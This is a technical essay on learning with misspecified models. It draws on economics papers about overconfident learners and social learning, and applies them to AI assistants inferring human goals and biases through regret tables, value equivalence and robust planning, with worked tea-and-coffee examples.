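A learner may move steadily away from a belief that was correct at the start, rather than choosing between two stable beliefs. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies someone who is certain that their ability is higher than it is. For example, a manager blames disappointing results on a colleague and takes over more of the work. This makes the results worse, which the manager takes as further evidence against the colleague.

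Their main example can be put into numbers. Let a be the manager's ability, φ the colleague's, and e the amount of freedom that the manager gives the colleague. The best amount of freedom equals φ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that average output is

a + φ − 0.8 |e − φ|

The true values of a and φ are both 0, but the manager is certain that a is 1. They start with the correct belief about the colleague, set e = 0, and expect an output of 1, but they get 0. If they had to keep e at 0, they would conclude that φ is −0.56, and no output would be lost. But they can change e, so they lower it to −0.56. Output falls to −0.44, so they lower their estimate of φ again, to −1.05 if they wait long enough before each change. They stop only when their estimate reaches −5, because the output they expect (1 − 5 = −4) then equals the output they get (−0.8 × 5 = −4).

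| Manager's error about own ability | Output lost per unit of misplaced freedom | Final belief about the colleague | Output lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too high, freedom fixed at 0 | 0.8 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 1 too high | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 too high | 0.8 | −5 | 4 |
| 1 too low | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The second and third rows illustrate that the more it matters to choose the right action, the further the learner ends up from it, a result Heidhues and colleagues call surprising and perverse. When each mistake causes a larger loss, the manager has worse results to explain and can attribute them only to the colleague's supposed failings.

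In the last row, the manager underrates themselves. Results are better than the manager expected, so they overrate the colleague and give them too much freedom. The resulting loss lowers their estimate of the colleague towards the truth. Heidhues and colleagues proved that the loss from underconfidence cannot exceed the size of the original error, whereas the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of it.

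Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through their total. Suppose the manager only has to choose how hard to work, and the best choice depends on the team's total ability, a + φ. The manager believes that a is 1, infers that φ is −1, and arrives at the correct total of 0. Similarly, a wrong β is harmless when the assistant can compensate by rescaling the inferred reward.

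In the harmful case, the manager has no obvious reason to suspect their model. In the long run they predict average output correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues proved that the manager's belief passes a test comparing the apparent noise in the results with the noise the manager expects. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, as the theory predicts, and that letting biased people experiment and gather new information sometimes made matters worse.

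None of this work concerns artificial assistants, but the mechanism plausibly applies to one that decides how much of a task to leave to a person. If the assistant overrates its own ability, it will attribute poor joint results to the person and take over more of the work. It would lose much less by underrating itself. A designer who is unsure of the assistant's ability should therefore probably fix the assistant's estimate of it at a low value. This applies provided that the best division of work depends on the assistant's ability and the person's ability in opposite ways, as it does for the manager.

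### Why some small errors wreck learning

The error in the manager's belief is proportional to their overconfidence, so a tiny error about their own ability does little damage. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) found a setting in which even a tiny error can ruin learning completely.

In their model, a large population tries to learn a fact, such as the quality of a new product. Each person gets one private clue at the start. In every later period they meet someone at random and see what that person did, which depends on that person's belief and tastes. If everyone knows how tastes vary across the population, everyone eventually learns the truth. But for any possible quality, some arbitrarily small misperception of those tastes makes the whole population certain of that quality, whatever the real one is.

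Suppose people slightly overestimate how many of the others are enthusiasts. Fewer people then buy the product than expected, whatever quality everyone believes it has, so everyone lowers their estimate of its quality. The lower estimates reduce sales, so sales still fall short of what people expect, and the estimates keep falling. The true quality cannot stop this, because it affects sales only through people's beliefs, and those beliefs depend less and less on the private clues that once linked them to the truth. Frick and colleagues say that learning becomes "decoupled" from the true state.

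*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. People in its setting also learn from a private signal and from what others did before them, but if their models are approximately correct, they almost surely all learn the truth. Apart from borderline cases, similar errors also lead to the same set of long-run outcomes.

The two results differ because Bohren and Hauser assume *uniformly informative actions*. This means that for each of the two possible states of the world in their model, some action is more common in that state than in the other, whatever people currently believe. People's actions therefore keep providing new information about the truth even after beliefs have nearly settled. The main result of Frick and colleagues also requires a continuous range of states rather than two.

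To see how the assumption helps, suppose a product is either good or bad, and 5 per cent of customers test it for themselves. Testers buy a good product 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, at some shared belief, non-testers who buy the product make up 47.5 per cent of all customers. Total sales are then 51.5 per cent for a good product and 48.5 per cent for a bad one. If everyone expects sales to be 1 percentage point higher than this, they still learn the truth, because sales of 51.5 per cent are closer to the 52.5 they expect of a good product than to the 49.5 they expect of a bad one. If they expect sales to be 2 points higher, a good product looks bad. The testers create a gap of 3 points between the two cases, so people still learn the truth if their error is less than about half that size.

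Having fewer possibilities to distinguish also helps. Frick and colleagues proved that with a finite number of possible states, people still learn the truth if their misperception is below some threshold. The threshold shrinks to zero as the states become more finely spaced. They suggest that a central bank or a consumer agency might sometimes do better to release only vague information.

### What carries over to an assistant

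Berk's theorem applies directly to a Bayesian assistant that watches independent choices by someone whose goal and habits stay the same. The results about populations apply only by analogy, because an assistant usually learns about one person, and that person knows their own goal. Because the goal keeps affecting the person's choices, this situation is closer to the one Bohren and Hauser study than to the one Frick and colleagues study. This suggests that small errors in the human model will usually stay harmless if the assistant considers a few clearly different goals.

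The protection may weaken when people accept whatever the assistant gives them. Suppose the assistant always serves the same drink and sees only whether the person sends it back. It expects people to return the wrong drink 10 per cent of the time and the right one 3 per cent of the time. An easy-going person gets the wrong drink but returns it only 4 per cent of the time. That is closer to the rate the assistant expects for the right drink, so after about 190 servings it is typically 99 per cent sure that the drink is right. To correct it in the long run, the person would have to return more than 5.9 per cent of the drinks.

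In this example, the assistant misjudges the person's behaviour by only 6 percentage points. When it watched them choose between two drinks, it expected someone who wanted coffee to pick tea 12 per cent of the time, and it would have learned which drink they wanted as long as the real figure was below 50 per cent. An error can be larger without doing harm when people with different goals behave more differently. People who accept whatever they get behave almost identically, even when their goals differ.

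Learning could become fully decoupled if assistants learned from one another, or from users whose choices mostly reflected earlier recommendations. Each assistant would then see evidence of what other assistants believed instead of what people wanted. This extrapolates from the work of Frick and colleagues, and none of these studies tested it. The source of evidence does matter for people in Bohren and Hauser's model, where those who overreact to information still learn the truth from their own signals, but their beliefs can cycle for ever when they learn from one another's choices.

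An assistant could also do better than these learners because it can ask questions and its designer can change its model. Economic models of this kind usually assume that learners never doubt their own model. But these models mostly hold the learner's surroundings fixed, while a person may change their tastes or adapt to the assistant.

### Which wrong models survive

Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, studies how the resting points move when circumstances change, for learners whose actions affect their later situation. Suppose a change, such as effort becoming less burdensome, would make the learner choose higher actions under any given belief. Ghosh proves that, under certain conditions, the lowest and highest of the long-run best-fitting hypotheses then rise too, as does long-run behaviour. The result gives only the direction of the change,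 but it does not require exact formulas for rewards or consequences. Ghosh also derives an upper limit on how much a learner loses in the long run by having a wrong model.

Learners who doubt their model might replace it. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey calls the question of which wrong models persist an emerging line of research. *Essays on Learning in Economic Theory* studies a learner who switches models only when the alternative fits the data sufficiently better.

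In the tea example, such a rule would detect a smaller bias but miss a larger, more damaging one. Suppose the assistant compares its model with the correct one and switches when the correct one makes the observed choices 20 times as probable. If nearness adds 1.5 to the appeal of tea, a person who wants coffee picks tea 73 per cent of the time, while the assistant expects 88 per cent from someone who wants tea. The correct model gains an average of 0.083 in log likelihood over the wrong one with each choice, so the assistant typically switches after about 36 choices. If nearness adds 2, the wrong model predicts the person's choices perfectly, so the assistant never has a reason to switch while the tea stays nearer.

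## Finding the parts of a human model that matter

More data may never reveal that a human model is wrong, so designers can start from the assistant's decisions and work out which differences between human models would change them.

### The regret table

1. List the human models that could plausibly describe the person, including systematic biases as well as different noise levels.
2. For each model, compute the assistant's best policy in the situations it will face.
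3. For every pair of models, calculate the regret of planning for model i when the person in fact follows model j.
4. Merge models that lead to the same policy.
5. Measure only what separates the remaining groups, starting where the regret is largest.

If π_i and π_j are two human models and BR(π_i) is the assistant's best response to π_i, the regret in step 3 is

regret(i, j) = J(π_j, BR(π_j)) − J(π_j, BR(π_i))

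Take the assistant that sees someone pick a drink and must then either serve one or ask which the person wants. Tea and coffee are equally likely, serving the right drink is worth 1, and asking is worth 0.8. Suppose the designer lists four models. Three have a β of 0.5, 2 and 5. The fourth has a β of 2 and adds 2 to the tea's appeal because the tea is nearer.

At β = 0.5, the assistant should always ask. At β = 2 or 5, it should serve whatever the person picked. If the tea is nearer, it should ask when the person picks tea but serve coffee when they pick coffee, because there is a 98 per cent chance that someone who reaches past the tea wants coffee.

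| Assumed model | True β = 0.5 | True β = 2 | True β = 5 | True β = 2, tea nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| β = 2 or β = 5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| β = 2, tea nearer | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second and third models share a row because they lead to the same policy, even though someone with a β of 2 makes about 18 times as many mistakes as someone with a β of 5. Overlooking nearness causes the largest regret, 0.25.

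The designer could separate the three remaining groups by telling people to fetch coffee when the tea is nearer. They would pick tea 38 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, at most 12 per cent at β = 2 or 5, and 88 per cent if nearness has the suspected effect. A few trials per person would usually be enough. Ghosal and colleagues also estimated β from people pursuing assigned rewards.

Merging models is safe only for the situations in the table. An assistant serving drinks can treat β = 5 and β = 7 alike, but the one handing out medicine could not, because at β = 7 it stopped asking. The table also needs one plan per model and one evaluation per pair, so twenty models need twenty plans and 400 evaluations. Laidlaw and colleagues built a similar table when they tested eight Minecraft assistants with eight simulated players, though they recorded progress on the house instead of regret.

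The first step is the hardest to do well. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) use a rule to generate a list of simulated people. The first person ignores the robot, the first robot responds as well as it can to that person, the next person responds to that robot, and so on. While the robot works, it estimates each candidate's probability by comparing the system's movements with those the candidate would have caused, giving older evidence less weight. It then plans for all the candidates in proportion to their probability. In simulations, the robot had a lower running penalty on its control objective than when it planned only for the most likely candidate. But the method describes everyone as a mixture of the listed candidates, so it cannot identify behaviour that the list leaves out.

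### What one parameter is worth

Let z be an unknown bias parameter, such as β or the pull of nearness, and let J(z, π) be the reward the assistant expects from policy π if the parameter is z. The expected value of learning z is

E_z[ max over π of J(z, π) ] − max over π of E_z[ J(z, π) ]

The first term is what the assistant earns on average if it learns z before choosing a policy, and the second is what it earns on average if it chooses without knowing z. The difference is the value of learning z. It is never negative, and it is zero if one policy is best for every possible z. By the threshold rule, information about a bias has value only if some plausible amount of the bias would move the evidence across the threshold.

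Suppose that β is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, and that nearness has no effect. An assistant that knows β serves the drink when β = 2, which is worth 0.88, and asks when β = 0.5, which is worth 0.80, so it averages 0.84. An assistant that doesn't know β does best by asking, which is worth 0.80, because serving averages only 0.75. Knowing β is therefore worth 0.04 per decision. If asking were worth only 0.5, serving would be best at both values of β, and knowing β would be worth nothing.

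The regret table contains the same information. An assistant that doesn't know β always asks, as in the table's first row. Its regret is 0 at β = 0.5 and 0.08 at β = 2, an average of 0.04. In general, the value of learning the right model is the average regret of the best policy available without learning it.

If all four models in the table are equally likely, the policy in the last row is best, and learning which model is right is worth 0.056. Learning only whether β is 0.5 is worth 0.022, and learning only whether nearness matters is worth 0.012. These add up to 0.034, well short of 0.056. An assistant that rules out nearness still doesn't know whether the person is reliable enough to make asking unnecessary. A designer who values each parameter separately can therefore underestimate the gain from measuring several together.

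### Matching only what planning uses

Researchers who build models of environments face a similar problem, because no model can reproduce everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model should reproduce only the quantities that planning uses. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly computes

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

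where v is its current estimate of how much each state is worth. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same answer in both, for every policy and function in the sets. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only a perfect model remains.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that if the designer can choose only among simplified models, picking the one that makes the data most probable, as is usual, may yield a model that is not value equivalent, even when another available model is.

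*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its correct total value, even if the individual steps are wrong. If this holds for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also best in reality. The model can be wrong about features that don't affect any policy's value. But leaving even one policy out of the requirement can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only one that is best in reality.

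Both papers concern environments, but the idea extends naturally to people, because an assistant that plans ahead treats the person as part of its environment. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to stay by the stove. Once the stock is hot, the person salts it 40 per cent of the time, stirs it 40 per cent, and leaves the kitchen 20 per cent. If the person leaves and the robot has gone too, the stock boils over, which loses 10. Staying loses 1.5 and going loses 2 on average, so the robot should stay.

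| Human model | Salts | Stirs | Leaves | KL divergence from the person | Robot's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | stay | 0 |
| never stirs | 80% | 0% | 20% | infinite | stay | 0 |
| leaves too rarely | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.04 | go | 0.5 |

The second model gets the worst possible score on the usual measure of prediction, but it is value equivalent for this decision. The assistant makes the wrong decision with the third model, even though that model predicts behaviour closely.

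An assistant uses a human model both to plan and to infer the person's goal. If people who want soup add salt while those who want sauce stir, the model that never predicts stirring would ruin the inference about the goal. A version of value equivalence for assistants would therefore have to cover both uses. One candidate requires J(π_H, π_R) to be the same under the real and assumed human models for every assistant policy π_R under consideration. Because π_R responds to everything the person has done, J reflects how well the assistant both infers goals and predicts actions.

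Even this requirement is stricter than a designer needs. The models with β = 2 and β = 5 predict different rewards for serving the drink, 0.88 and 0.99, so they are not value equivalent. But they lead to the same actions, so the regret table merges them.

A planner also tends to favor plans that its model overrates, since a plan that looks better than it is has a good chance of being chosen. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) address this by training a simulator as a game between two players. One player looks for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. A simulator trained this way can ignore a television showing static in the background, while a model trained to predict everything would waste capacity on it.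 In control tasks, the method cut prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

The designer of an assistant could apply this method by searching for the plan whose success depends most on a doubtful prediction about the person, then testing that prediction with real people. For the robot at the stove, the designer would check how often people leave the kitchen rather than whether they stir.

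### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Some differences in a regret table cannot be measured by watching people. Someone who picks tea every day may want tea, may want coffee but take whatever is nearer, may not care what they drink, or may hate tea and reliably choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem arises for any observed behavior.

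Armstrong and Mindermann treat a human model as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy, so that the person's behaviour is π = p(R). The assistant knows π in every situation and tries to infer p and R. Every reward function is compatible with π, because one possible human model ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They add a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible.

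Scientists usually escape this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that produces both p and R can also produce the behaviour, with one extra instruction that applies p to R. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that limit:

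- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations takes only a few more instructions to write as a program than the behaviour itself does, so a preference for simplicity favours them at least as much as the true explanation, to within those few instructions. We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish any explanation from one in which the person has the opposite goals and the opposite way of pursuing them, because reversing both takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of the program.

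Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, and these sizes vary. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much someone will pay for a product, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, so judging a particular choice irrational adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The proofs depend on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest.

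The three absurd explanations would lead an assistant to act very differently. If it believed the first, it would see no reason to prefer any action. If it believed the second, it would help people do what they already do, which is often tolerable. If it believed the third, it would try to stop them. A designer who accepts that goals and biases cannot be fully separated can still use a regret table to find which confusions are dangerous.

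### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few would let an assistant learn the rest from data.

One such assumption is that a bias works the same way in similar situations. In the tea example, swapping the drinks' positions would then distinguish two people who behave identically when the tea is nearer. The one who wants coffee but is drawn to the nearer drink would switch to coffee, while the one who wants tea and ignores distance would usually still pick tea.

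The swap shows that distance affects someone's choice, but not whether they are biased towards near things or sensibly avoid walking. An assistant that brings them the drink can serve coffee either way. The difference would matter if the assistant were deciding whether to spend money on moving the coffee machine.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether assumptions like this are enough. They simulated twelve kinds of people in gridworlds. One kind planned perfectly, five each had a different bias, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned how each kind of person turns rewards into actions, on the assumption that each kind plans the same way in every gridworld.

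That assumption still allows the mirror image, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards, and it then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started it out as a nearly perfect planner, on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The first two columns of numbers show how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

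| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, perfect planner | Correct predictions of perfect planner's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| network, learns from known rewards first | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| network, starts near perfect, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| network, learns with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
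| exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

With neither extra assumption, the network predicted actions best but earned almost no reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The exact planner predicted the perfect planner's actions worst but earned the most reward from them. Its accuracy may be low partly because several actions are often equally good, so a planner can be right about the goal and still guess the wrong action.

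Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learning biases, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact method. Their full results suggest that the biases mattered less than the noise. For all five biased people without noise, the exact planner ignored the bias and still earned 87.5 to 98.9 per cent of the maximum, more than either learning method. The researchers suggest that an assistant in these gridworlds only needs to find the best location, which even a biased person usually reaches eventually. With noisy people, the exact planner earned as little as 8.7 per cent of the maximum. A designer who started with a regret table might have concluded that modelling the noise was more urgent than modelling the biases, at least for this task.

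Evidence about what happens in a person's brain as they decide could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Different steps lead to the call in each case, so someone who could read them would know which goal she has. They would first need to know what each step in her brain means, which requires further assumptions.

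Asking Alice doesn't avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. Asking helps only if the assistant assumes that people's answers usually reflect what they want. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and most of the practical remedies rely on something like it.

### Acting on a model that may be wrong

An assistant can estimate a person's bias while it works. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built one that infers a person's rewards and biases together while advising them on a new problem. In one simulation, a shopkeeper who consistently over- or underestimated demand decided how much of three products to make over 50 rounds. The shopkeeper earned 123.7 alone and 185.5 with the adviser. A system that watched ten decisions and then took over earned 165.6, and one that was given the shopkeeper's reward function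 and made every decision earned 187.6. Versions of the adviser that assumed the same thing about everyone, whether optimism, pessimism or no bias, did significantly worse than the one that estimated the bias.

This approach assumes that the designer knows the form of the bias but not its size. The simulated people's behavior always fit the adviser's model, so De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the assumed form is wrong. They point out that giving advice still provides some protection because people can reject bad suggestions, though a biased person may accept them.

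#### Targeted questions

An assistant that has worked out what it doesn't know can ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot that learns from demonstrations in which people neglected some features of the task, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to someone nearby. The robot identifies the neglected features, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks people to compare movements that differ in those features. In simulations, it earned 13.0 per cent more reward after five questions than a robot using the standard method, and 11.3 per cent more after ten.

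In a study with 12 people, the robot also did better when it told participants which feature to attend to. But the experimenters had told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself. If it identified the wrong one, it would discard good evidence. The method addresses missing information about rewards rather than biases, and it still needs a human model to interpret the answers.

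The robot chooses the question it expects will most reduce its uncertainty, which may not be the question most likely to change what it does. A designer who cares about regret could instead rank questions by the value of learning the answer, but this would take much more computation.

#### Noticing that nothing fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers β along with the person's goal. If the person looks unreliable under every goal on the robot's list, the list is probably incomplete. The earlier heater, which assumes that people want either more or less warmth, is a simple example. Suppose it starts with β equally likely to be 0 or 2, and one step in temperature is worth 1. An order for the middle setting has a probability of 0.33 if β = 0 and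 0.12 if β = 2. After one such order, the probability that β = 0 rises to 0.74, and after three, to 0.96. The heater's beliefs about whether the person wants more or less warmth do not change.

When people correct a robot arm by pushing it, Bobu and colleagues estimate β as

β = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they dislike effort. Someone who tilts a cup upright may lower it slightly by accident. If the robot's model includes height but not tilt, the robot detects a hard push that barely changed the height. With k = 2, λ = 1, |u|² = 5 and |u*|² = 1, β is only 0.25.

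The robot then scales its update by the probability that its features can explain the push, so it keeps its previous beliefs if they certainly can't. In one demonstration, a robot with a fixed β misread a person's attempts to level a cup as a preference about height and began to move erratically. The robot that estimated β barely changed its beliefs, though it didn't learn to keep the cup level either.

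Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing goal for ordinary noise, especially if its list of goals is rich enough to explain almost anything. More varied input would eventually expose the problem, but observing more choices would not reveal the effect of nearness if the tea were always nearer.

#### Planning for the bad cases

An assistant can also accept its uncertainty and choose a plan that is never terrible. In the regret table, the policy for people drawn to the nearer tea has the lowest maximum regret, 0.10, so a designer who wants to minimise the worst regret would choose it. A designer who wants to maximise the worst-case reward would instead have the assistant always ask, which guarantees a reward of 0.80 but gives up 0.19 if β is 5.

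Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning only for the worst case makes assistants uselessly timid, like a car that never joins a busy motorway. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ]

In this formula, ψ is how well the policy does under one possible reward function, and CVaR_α is the average of ψ over the worst cases, which together have a probability of 1 − α. The designer sets λ between 1, where risk has no effect, and 0, where only the worst cases count. In a simulated factory where neglecting old machines usually did little harm but occasionally caused very large losses, the policy with λ = 1 never replaced any parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced expected reward but greatly improved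 results in the worst cases.

The designer can also define ψ as the improvement over what the person did. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the assistant then imitates the person where it is unsure of the reward and tries to do better where it is confident. This approach is only as safe as the person's own behaviour. It also takes the assistant's beliefs about rewards as given. In one of the paper's experiments, those beliefs came from a Boltzmann model with a β of 10. If the human model makes the assistant confident of the wrong goal, the right goal may barely count even among the worst cases the method considers.

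#### One order, five ways of reasoning

For the order of 250 cups, the assistant starts 60 per cent sure that the person wants coffee and can ask at a loss of 0.2. It assumes that β is 2 and, except in the last row, that nearness has no effect. The table shows how many tea picks in a row would make it order tea without asking. The last column gives the probability of that run for someone who wants coffee but is drawn to the nearer tea.

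| How the assistant reasons | Tea picks before it orders tea | Probability if the person wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary updating | 4 | 60% |
| considers only the worst 5% of cases | 6 | 47% |
| allows that β may be 0 instead of 2 | 14 | 17% |
| gives each observation a quarter of its weight | 16 | 13% |
| allows that nearness may add 2 to the tea's appeal | 61 | 0.04% |

The second, third and fourth methods assume very little about what is wrong with the human model, but they only delay the mistake. Even if the assistant gives each choice a quarter of the usual weight, it will typically order tea after about 21 choices. Weaker updating also slows learning when the model is right, so someone who really wants tea has to show it four times as often.

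With the last method, the assistant stays undecided no matter how many choices this person makes, but only if the designer has considered nearness as an explanation and given it a reasonable prior probability. The assistant also has to keep asking, losing 0.2 per order, until someone swaps the drinks.
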